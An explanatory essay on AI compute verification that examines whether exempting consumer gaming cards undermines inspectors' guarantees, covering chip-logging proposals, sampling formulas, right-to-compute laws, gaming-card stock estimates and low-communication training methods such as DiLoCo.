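# Keeping consumer chips from becoming a loophole in AI compute verification

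## What would a compute verification regime check, and why would it leave ordinary chips alone?

Compute verification is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. A government or an international body, the verifier, would check that nobody trains an AI model with more computation than the parties have agreed to allow, mostly by tracking the chips that such training needs. Most proposals cover only the specialised chips in data centres and leave out the graphics cards and processors in people's own computers. This raises the question of whether someone could gather enough of these consumer chips to train a forbidden model in secret.

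"Compute" means both the computing work that goes into a model and the hardware that does it. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, an AI chip for server racks, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s on the arithmetic that AI training uses, or nearly 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses that speed to calculate how many H100s it would take to train a given model in a year if every chip ran at full speed the whole time. PaLM, a large language model that Google presented in 2022, would take 82. A hypothetical successor with a trillion parameters, requiring 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 4,000. A rule has to add up chips of different makes, so it can count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is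 any amount of hardware with the speed of one H100.

A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which the rule applies to a training run. The rule might require the developer to report the run, ask permission for it, or not do it at all.

Compute appeals to people who design such rules because it is hard to hide. Data and code can be sent as files, but a large training run occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and those chips draw power, need cooling and come from a handful of factories. The organisations that can afford all this tend to be large enough to cope with the paperwork. Compute also loosely tracks what a model can do, though Shavit concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. A FLOP threshold is therefore a proxy for danger, and verification does not solve the problem of where to set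 it.

An AI verifier would have to learn something about what ran on the chips, not just where the data centres were. A run that produces a useful medical model and a run that produces a tool for criminals need the same hardware, and at most the code and the data differ. Shavit compares this with uranium. The same types of centrifuge produce reactor fuel and bomb material, but they run for longer and in a different configuration when the aim is a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore got the job of checking what countries did with their equipment.

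### Logs, transcripts and a chip directory

The framework in Shavit's paper intervenes on the chip, at the data centre and along the supply chain. It assumes a developer who is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant, and who may be able to use a state's hackers.

The work on the chip relies on the fact that a large model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, do not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in the cluster holds a slice of them. The chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would pause the computation at random moments, so that the owner cannot prepare for them, and copy the current slice to storage. It would also compute a hash of that slice, a short string that serves as a fingerprint because no one can feasibly find other data that yields the same string. The firmware would save the hash in memory that only it can write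 to, or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer would keep the slice itself, so this step would reveal no trade secrets.

The verifier can't learn anything about a training run from its fingerprint alone, so the developer would keep a transcript of each run at the data centre: the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model at intervals. When an inspector finds a fingerprint, the developer would have to produce the transcript that leads to it. Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier would pick short stretches to rerun and check whether each ends close to the recorded copy. The reruns would happen on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and the verifier would receive only the verdict. With a genuine transcript, the verifier could check, among other things, whether the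 run stayed within a FLOP limit, whether the training data included code for cyber-attacks, and how the finished model scores on a test.

This works only if the verifier knows which chips exist, so the supply-chain part of the framework is a directory of chip owners. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training. An international consortium could therefore count chips as they leave the production line, follow them through packaging to the first buyer, and update the directory whenever an owner resells or scraps one. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the directory, using a formula to set the sample size from the number of chips the owner has and the size of training run they want to catch. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. A single chip with an incriminating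 fingerprint would be enough to catch a run. Physical inspection matters because, as Shavit accepts, an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features, though seldom without leaving marks.

In 2023 the framework was only a proposal, and its author presented it as a list of problems for others to solve. The hardest is probably checking that a training transcript is genuine. Existing methods for this were rules of thumb, and researchers had already shown ways to fool some of them. The framework needs something stronger, because a cheater knows the true training history and may be willing to spend more on forging a false one than the original run cost. AI chips are also used for climate modelling and other scientific work, and there was no straightforward way to tell from a chip's activity which job it was doing. Chipmakers had also already sold hundreds of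 thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to add those features or even find the chips.

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six ways of verifying an agreement. One uses security features inside the chip, as the 2023 framework does. Two use equipment outside the chip, either taps on the cables between chips or sensors that measure things like power use. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Some of the chip features are already common because customers want them for cybersecurity. But Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect that determined states could get round the hardware-based methods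 until research has advanced a good deal. If they are right, two governments that wanted to verify a limit soon would rely mainly on human sources.

### Exempt by kind, exempt by quantity

Two different exemptions hide behind the phrase "ordinary chips", and discussions of the loophole often run them together.

An exemption by kind puts a whole class of hardware, usually gaming cards, outside the rules. The verifier does not register these chips, no matter who owns them or how many there are. An exemption by quantity lets a person or firm hold a small number of chips of any kind, including the most powerful (say, up to sixteen H100s), and the rules apply only above that number.

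Shavit uses both. The framework exempts consumer cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 by kind, because it covers only specialised accelerators with fast links to one another. The technical reason for the distinction is the interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data while they work on one model. An H100 can pass 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, and an RTX 4090 only 64. Chips training a large model constantly exchange big tables of numbers, so slower links make training much less efficient. Licence terms also often forbid companies to put consumer cards into data centres.

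A few private individuals buy data-centre chips, and the framework can exempt them as long as their chips make up a small share of the total. Under the proposal, it would ideally also exempt some chips used in education and small-scale research, where the burden of compliance would be disproportionate.

The paper's third exemption exists for a technical reason, not to spare small users. Nobody can yet tell AI training from climate modelling on the chip, so some fraction of the chips in large data centres, possibly a large number, would have to run without the logging firmware. The verifier's guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners submit to monitoring, and Shavit proposes pressing owners to submit a growing share over time. Better methods of recognising AI training would close this gap but would not address gaming cards.

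Exemptions by kind and by quantity fail in different ways. Exempting gaming cards is safe as long as they are bad at large-scale training. If new software overcame the slow links between them, every such card in the world would become relevant at once, and no record would show where they are. In 2023, Shavit cited research suggesting that large-scale training on consumer chips may be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. An exemption for small holdings covers chips already known to be powerful. The danger there is aggregation, in which many small holdings are combined to do what the rule restricts, and safety depends on somebody knowing who owns the chips. Baker and colleagues address this risk when they include "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" among the things a verifier must rule out.

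### Why exempt anything

Shavit's main argument for leaving ordinary chips alone is that enforcing rules on small models through hardware would mean policing what citizens do on their personal computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He acknowledges that his framework cannot stop small-scale training and that small models can do serious harm, for instance by steering drones in a terrorist attack. But he also counts the framework's inability to detect small runs as a merit, because it limits how an authoritarian government could use it. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. One safeguard they propose is to restrict verification to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips in use for several months.

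Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could monitor a world stock of ten million data-centre chips for training runs of around 10^25 FLOP, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The work grows with the number of chips, and including gaming cards would add a great many slower devices that sit in private rooms and are resold without records. Data-centre operators already keep inventories and can receive inspectors during office hours.

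Nearly everything people do with these devices is also harmless. They play games, edit video, run a small model at home or teach a class. Shavit thinks many AI models should be legal to train, and that developers should release them for everyone's benefit. A requirement to register all capable hardware would fall almost entirely on people who were never going to train anything dangerous, and it would presumably catch very few violations.

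The last reason is political. An international regime of this type works only while its members consent to it, and Shavit argues from the history of arms control that the strictest possible verification can make countries less willing to comply. Developers, too, will accept a 1% overhead far more easily than a 20% one. None of this is specific to gaming cards, but a government that needs voters to support the regime will find it easier to persuade them if it can say that their computers are not affected.

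### Right-to-compute laws

That last consideration has begun to enter US law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first state law of its kind, took effect in April 2025. It derives a right to own and use computing tools from the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. Any government action that restricts private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act defines such an interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include addressing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data-centre buildings. The list is open, so a court could perhaps add the prevention of dangerous AI training, and the preamble mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing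 may endanger the public.

The act binds the state of Montana, its counties and its towns, but it expressly does not displace federal law, so it would not block a federal statute implementing a verification treaty. It also does not distinguish by size. "Computational resources" covers any hardware, software, network or infrastructure that helps to process data, from a laptop to a hall full of H100s. Montana would therefore have to pass the same test to restrict private use of large clusters as to restrict private use of gaming cards.

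Other states have been slower. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is still a bill. It would protect lawful "use, development, deployment, or possession" of computing resources against state agencies and local governments, but its definition of a state agency leaves out the legislature. A committee advanced the bill with amendments on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. In August, the Ohio House's page, *House Bill 392*, showed no vote by the full House. New Hampshire's version based the right on privacy as well as property and free expression. NetChoice, a technology industry group, welcomed the bill partly for that reason in its testimony, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). The bill did not become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as having gone to interim study.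 An earlier attempt to write the right into the state's constitution failed in the House.

Exempting gaming cards would not by itself make a verification regime acceptable to these advocates. Barkley and Chinault, who work on government affairs at the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, give the example of a family that needs special approval for a home server or a local AI system. No serious verification proposal asks for that. But they also object to compute thresholds in general, including those that affect only the largest developers. They opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have placed duties on developers of very large models. They accept that its thresholds covered only the biggest companies, but argue that a threshold is easy to lower once it is in law. They think government should regulate harmful conduct and leave computing capacity alone.

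Critics suspect other motives. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports their warning that such laws could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. It also notes that Montana's text is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for state lawmakers to adopt, and that a similar measure failed in committee in Idaho. The breadth of the Montana definition gives the critics some support, because a law meant only for households could have been explicitly limited to them.

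### The price of an exempt stock

The argument against exempting any chips from a ban on training above a certain size is that the banned training could take place on them. Shavit accepts this premise. Because some old chips cannot be traced and consumer chips can be used for training, though inefficiently, a verifier cannot be sure of detecting training runs below some size.

How much the floor matters depends on the rule. If developers only have to report large training runs, an occasional unreported run leaves the government less well informed, but the other reports are still useful. If the rule bans creating a dangerous capability, a single violation could defeat it, because the model's owner can copy the weights undetectably and consumer chips can run many models that they could not have trained efficiently. The floor for such a ban would therefore have to be safely below what it takes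 to create the capability.

Defenders of the exemption reply that the rules need only catch the largest training runs. New abilities tend to appear first in the biggest models, which are also the models society most needs time to prepare for. These models need the most specialised hardware, so they are the hardest to train in secret. On this view, small overshoots matter little because a model's error falls at best with the logarithm of its training compute. Shavit infers from this that missing a violation of less than double the limit may have limited consequences.

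This reply works well for a rule that follows the frontier but poorly for a rule about a fixed capability, because better algorithms and faster chips keep reducing the number of chips that any given ability requires. Shavit recognises this and suggests that enforcement could gradually extend to smaller quantities of specialised chips. If training on consumer hardware became practical for bad actors, he says possible responses would include fitting consumer chips with monitoring equipment, searching for undeclared data centres and regulating fast network switches. Monitoring consumer chips is close to what Barkley and Chinault fear. Their worry that thresholds will creep downwards is reasonable, since technical progress would create pressure to lower them even if every official involved wanted to leave private computers alone.

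## How much does the exemption weaken what inspectors can guarantee?

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would use a random sample of chips to infer how the others had been used. Every term in the formula for the sample size refers to chips in the verifier's directory, so the guarantee doesn't extend to chips outside it.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a company has C chips in the directory, each able to perform r FLOP in a day, and the rule forbids training runs above H FLOP. If the company takes T days over a forbidden run, it needs at least H/(rT) chips. That assumes every chip works at full speed the whole time. Real runs are less efficient, so they occupy more chips and are easier to catch. An inspector who picks one of the company's chips at random therefore hits the run with a probability of at least

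H / (rTC)

The chip must also hold a trace of the run. The firmware saves a fingerprint of the weights at random moments, f times a day on average. If inspections are M days apart, the chance that a chip saves nothing between them is e^(−fM), by the Poisson formula for random events with a constant average rate. Shavit assumes one fingerprint every ten days and monthly inspections (f = 0.1, M = 30), so the chance of no fingerprint is e^(−3), or 5%, and the chance of at least one is 95%.

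Multiplying the two gives the probability q that a single inspected chip exposes the run:

q = H / (rTC) × (1 − e^(−fM))

If the inspectors check s chips in a round, they miss the run with probability (1 − q)^s. There are T/M rounds while the run lasts, so they miss it every time with probability (1 − q)^(sT/M). For a chance of detection p, that number must be no larger than 1 − p. Solving for s gives the number of chips to inspect in each round:

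s ≥ (M/T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the limit equals PaLM's training run, 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. One H100 would need about 29,600 days for that run, so the company would have to use 988 of them, or 0.99% of its stock, to finish in 30 days. Multiplying that share by 95% gives a q of about 0.94%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors have to check about 245 chips a month, or 2,980 a year, which is roughly 3% of the company's stock.

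Using fewer chips for longer would do little to help the company avoid detection. Over a full year the run needs only 82 H100s, or 0.08% of the stock, but inspectors then have twelve monthly chances to catch it instead of one, and the formula still gives 245 chips to inspect each month. Shavit finds that making a run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, because the same number of fingerprints is spread across more chips.

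The following rows from Shavit's table show how many H100s inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of detection. GPT-3 is a 2020 language model from OpenAI. The last two rows are projections for larger versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind.

| Size of run to catch | FLOP | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
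| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The last row has a gap because 1,000 H100s could not finish that run within a year. Otherwise, the sample grows in proportion to the stock and shrinks in proportion to the size of the run. A limit at the level of GPT-3 would mean inspecting about a quarter of all chips every year, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for a limit at the level of the trillion-parameter model.

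The guarantee is a little weaker than the table suggests, because the 90% applies to runs that reach 2H, not to runs that go slightly over H. A fingerprint from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the company could lawfully have stopped there, so only later fingerprints are incriminating. A verifier that wants the guarantee to begin at the legal limit can use half the limit in the formula, but this requires twice as many inspections.

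### How many inspectors?

Auditing companies one at a time could miss a joint run to which several companies each lend a small share of their chips, and a government could force them to do this. Shavit proposes treating all the registered chips in the world as a single stock, which takes many more samples and is probably practical only for very large runs.

Shavit's estimate of about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has, comes from this calculation. The calculation assumes that each of the ten million chips is three times as fast as an H100, and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. The formula gives roughly 232,000 inspections a year. One inspector might manage at least 1,000 a year, especially if owners bring the chips to a central place. If the guarantee has to start at 10^25 FLOP itself, the number of inspectors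 doubles to 464, which would still make a small agency.

Ten million chips at three times the speed of an H100 make 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Most of its estimates for individual chips are uncertain by a factor of about two. The total includes only dedicated AI accelerators, not gaming cards.

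For 20 million H100-equivalents, Shavit's formula gives about 155 inspectors, fewer than the original estimate. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, and the verifier will need about 390 inspectors for the same limit. At that rate, a regime with a fixed FLOP limit would have to more than double its staff every year or find a way to inspect chips remotely.

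### Chips outside the directory

All of this applies only to chips the verifier can sample. If someone trains a forbidden model entirely on exempt cards, no registered chips are in the run, so q is zero and (1 − q)^s equals one for every value of s. The verifier would have no chance of finding the run by sampling, whether it had 230 inspectors or 23,000.

The 90% is therefore the chance that inspectors notice a forbidden run if the run used registered chips, not the chance that nobody has broken the rule. After a year of clean inspections, a government can reasonably be more confident about its rival's data centres, but it has learned nothing about what its rival did with gaming cards.

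Shavit does not calculate how high this puts the floor under the runs that a verifier can rule out, but the calculation is short. The largest run that a given set of exempt chips could complete is

number of chips × speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × duration

We assume that each card can perform 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a seventh of the speed of an H100. This is a high estimate, since only high-end gaming cards are that fast. We also assume that slow links hold the cards to 10% of their speed and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One card then contributes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand cards could complete a run of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a million cards could complete one of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

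The first figure is less than half of what GPT-3 took. The second is about the size of the trillion-parameter run in Shavit's table.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold that exists in law, in the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure. Under the same assumptions, the floor is 1/77 of this threshold for a thousand cards, reaches it at about 77,000 cards, and is 13 times the threshold for a million.

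These numbers are rough, and an error in any factor changes the result proportionally. Training for a year instead of 100 days would multiply the floor by 3.65. The floor would triple if the cards achieved 30% of their speed and fall to a tenth if they achieved 1%. This fraction is the least certain of the four factors because it depends on how well training software handles slow links. The calculation also ignores memory, and a card that cannot hold its part of the model contributes nothing, however fast it is.

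A verifier thus faces two limits on what it can rule out. Hiring more inspectors lowers the limit that comes from sampling but not the one that comes from the exempt stock, and the guarantee is only as good as the worse of the two. If a rival could gather a million exempt cards, a verifier with enough inspectors to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP in data centres still could not promise that no such runs had taken place.

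Inspecting data centres remains useful below the floor. It pushes violators onto less efficient chips, where the same run takes longer and costs more, and some will presumably give up. But this only deters violations, and a government that has agreed to hold back its own AI companies will want to know which violations it can rule out.

### How many gaming cards are there?

Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, puts worldwide shipments of graphics cards for PCs at 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million in all of 2025. He attributes the recent fall largely to AI, because data centres' demand for memory has raised component prices and many buyers will no longer pay the price of a card. He forecasts shipments of 33.6 million in 2028.

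The number of cards in use is harder to determine because the published figures are forecasts, and they change. Peddie (2025) forecast 152 million by the end of 2029 in *Global add-in board market*. Less than a year later, Peddie forecast 193 million by the end of 2030 in *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. About 170 million today seems a fair guess. It lies between the two forecasts and equals nearly four years of sales at the 2025 rate.

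Some estimates are much larger. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* forecasts an installed base of almost three billion graphics processors, but that count includes the weak ones built into ordinary PC processors, few of which could contribute anything to a large training run.

At 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, 170 million cards would together be as fast as about 25 million H100s. Most cards are slower, so the true figure is lower, perhaps several times lower. The exempt stock is still significant compared with the 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025. It is shrinking quickly relative to AI chips, because sales of AI computing capacity more than double each year while sales of gaming cards are falling.

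### What one actor can gather

Including all 170 million cards in the floor calculation gives about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than the largest run in Shavit's table, a hypothetical Chinchilla with ten trillion parameters. By that estimate, a regime that exempts gaming cards could rule out almost no training runs and would hardly be worth building.

How much the exemption weakens inspectors' guarantees depends on how many cards one actor, or one group acting together, could bring under its control without the verifier noticing. Counting the whole stock gives only an upper limit, because nobody can use all of it. The cards belong to tens of millions of people who bought them for their own purposes, and a training run needs its chips to work on the same model for months.

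Shavit's inspector estimate reasonably pooled all the world's registered chips, since a government can put pressure on a handful of companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But no government could secretly commandeer millions of gaming computers from its citizens. A volunteer project could borrow many cards without buying any, but it would have to advertise for participants, so the verifier would hear of it too.

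The floor therefore depends on whom the verifier is worried about. A thousand cards are about 0.002% of a year's sales, so the purchase would not show up in market statistics, and a small company could afford it. A verifier should assume that any moderately well-funded group can gather that many. This assumption does little to weaken what the verifier can guarantee, because the resulting floor of about 10^23 FLOP is far below the limits under discussion.

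A million cards is about 9% of a quarter's worldwide sales. In the third quarter of 2025, by Peddie's figures, 12 million cards sold for $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. At that price, a million cards would have cost over $700 million, and cards as fast as the calculation assumes cost more. A state or a very large company could afford this, but nearly all criminal groups could not.

Chip smuggling into China gives some evidence of how many chips determined buyers can obtain when a government is trying to stop them. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Juniewicz estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. Those were data-centre chips, and they went to many buyers over several years, so they do not show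 what a single secret project could collect. Still, the median estimate equals the raw speed of more than four million of the gaming cards in the floor calculation, and buying those cards would be legal under a regime that exempts them. It would therefore be imprudent to assume that a large state could not get a million gaming cards.

By the same estimate, gaming cards may not be the biggest gap in the guarantee. At 10% of peak speed for 100 days, 660,000 H100-equivalents would complete a run of 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, over four times what a million gaming cards could do. Their fast links would probably let them achieve much more than 10%. If several hundred thousand data-centre chips are missing from a verifier's directory when it starts work, it already cannot rule out a large secret run, and registering every gaming card in the world would not reduce the size of the run those missing chips could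 complete.

### What would it take to inspect every card?

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, inspecting each of 170 million cards once a year would take 170,000 inspectors, about 600 times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. But nobody proposes to inspect every data-centre chip either, so this figure is a less conclusive argument for the exemption than it looks. A fair comparison would count the inspectors needed to check a sample of the cards.

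Although there are many gaming cards, inspecting a random sample of them would take few people, because each card is slow and a large run would need so many that the sample would soon include one used in the run. For 170 million cards at 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives just under 200,000 inspections a year, or about 200 inspectors' work. If the cards achieve only 10% of that speed, the run would need ten times as many cards, and about 20 inspectors would be enough.

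Sampling works only if each card keeps a record of what it computed, so every card would need logging firmware like that in Shavit's framework. Without it, an inspector would learn only where the card was. The inspectors would also need a legal right to examine computers in private homes. At 200,000 inspections a year, they would check over 16,000 cards a month. Two or three of those would come from the forbidden run if there was one, and in months without one, everyone they visited would be innocent.

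The verifier would also need a directory of every card's owner, updated after each second-hand sale between strangers. Any card missing from it would be outside the sample, just as exempt cards are now. A directory 99% complete would still omit 1.7 million cards. Most would belong to people who had neglected the paperwork, but anyone planning a forbidden run would deliberately keep their cards out of the directory.

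## Can ordinary chips do the work of a data-centre cluster?

The largest run that exempt cards could complete depends heavily on how much of their speed they keep when training one model together. The estimate of the floor assumed they keep 10%, which was little more than a guess. Several groups have since trained large models over slow links and published how much speed they lost, and one of them used some gaming cards in a 2026 run.

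### A gaming card beside a data-centre chip

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, and its B200, a data-centre chip, come from the same generation of designs. Nvidia's specifications show how far apart they are:

| | RTX 5090 | B200 | B200 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit arithmetic | 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 11 times |
| Memory | 32 GB | 180 GB | 6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 4.5 times |
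| Link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 14 times |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The gap between the two chips is widest in link speed, where the data-centre chip is 14 times as fast as the consumer chip. The ratio was the same for the H100 and RTX 4090, which Shavit compared in 2023, and both of the newer chips have links twice as fast as those.

The gaming card is much cheaper, with the RTX 5090 going on sale at $1,999. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. That advantage has probably shrunk, because the H100 was only about six times as fast as the best gaming card of its time, while the B200 is eleven times as fast.

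Theoretical speed is the speed a chip would reach if it never had to wait for data. IAPS forecast that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. A card with a third of the speed at a tenth of the price is still better value, at least before the owner pays for servers, electricity and engineers. IAPS also judged that the practical obstacles, such as driver software and the physical shape of the cards, were manageable with substantial engineering effort.

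That forecast is about a buyer who puts the cards into data centres and can build a fast network between them. Cards in thousands of separate homes can communicate only over the internet. This is a very different case, and most of the published evidence is about it.

### Why training needs fast links

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the error (the gradient) and adjusts all the weights slightly. A single chip would take far too long and could not hold a large model, so developers divide the work among many chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways of doing so, each of which produces a different kind of traffic between chips.

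In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model, and the usual way of averaging sends roughly twice that amount through each group's link.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next, and gradients travel back in the opposite direction. The amount of data sent grows with the width of the model and the amount of text, and the chips have to send it continuously instead of once per step.

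Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer across chips, which must combine their partial results in every layer before the next can begin. This needs the fastest links, so developers normally keep it inside one server, where chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. Servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A home connection carries a few hundred megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the rate between servers and a ten-thousandth of the rate inside one.

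Large runs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s using all three and a fourth that divides long texts. The chips worked in lockstep, so one failure could stop the whole run, and Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A run on home computers would be interrupted every few minutes, because people switch their machines off or need them for other things, such as games.

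Faster links would allow larger training runs, but data movement would still limit their size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology, even data centres cannot efficiently complete a three-month run above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because moving the data would take longer than the calculations.

### Local steps, then an averaged update

Training a large model over home connections is impractical with ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the training time for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). At a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each update would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

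Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic by letting the copies of the model drift apart for a while. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Each worker, which may be one machine or a whole cluster, starts from the same weights and receives its own share of the data. It then trains alone for H steps. At the end it subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with:

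Δ = starting weights − weights after H steps

The workers average their Δs and treat the average as one large gradient. They apply it to the starting weights with momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next. Every worker then begins another H steps from the new weights. The workers communicate once every H steps instead of after every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H.

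Local steps combine well with compression. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a run that used both on a model with 72.7 billion parameters, and its settings make a convenient example:

- An uncompressed update has 72.7 billion numbers of 32 bits each, or about 291 GB. Sending it at 60 megabits a second takes nearly 11 hours, and ordinary data parallelism would require that at every step.
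- With 30 local steps between exchanges, the 11 hours come once in 30 steps, or about 22 minutes per step.
- The run sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. That makes the update 146 times smaller, about 2 GB, which takes four and a half minutes to send.

Together the two savings cut the traffic by a factor of almost 4,400, so sending takes an average of nine seconds per step. Each worker stores what it did not send and adds it to its next update, so most of the information still arrives, but late. Downloading the other workers' updates takes extra time.

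### What the laboratory experiments found

Averaging after many local steps is not mathematically the same as averaging at every step, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation. The original experiment was reassuring but small. Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60 to 400 million parameters, mostly with eight workers and 500 local steps between averages. Their main comparison used a 150-million-parameter model and measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation and 500 times as much communication. Training for eight times as many steps in sequence did better still, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

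The same paper found little benefit from combining many more machines. Going from 8 to 64 workers used eight times as much computation but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. Ordinary training also gains less and less from larger batches, so low communication is not the only cause. Still, adding machines lowered perplexity much less than adding the same amount of computing time.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the loss of quality more systematically on Google's data-centre chips, with 30 local steps. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight copies. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, the difference had disappeared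 by 2.4 billion parameters. They used these trends to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. At those sizes, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training and used over 100 times less communication.

A 1.1% higher error matters because error falls so slowly as computation increases that even small differences take a lot of extra computation to make up. Epoch AI calculates that the penalty for eight copies is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less computation. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate with every further eightfold increase, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to train the same model. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the measurements, which covered at most eight copies. The penalty might also be smaller for larger models, as it was in the experiments.

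Later work at Google has mostly tried to reduce the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in pieces at different times while training continues, so the links don't have to carry it all at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that all workers finish together. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a worker that fails rejoins later. With eight workers, again on data-centre chips, the method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could also continue on fewer chips after a failure. The method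 also worked with a mix of faster and slower chips.

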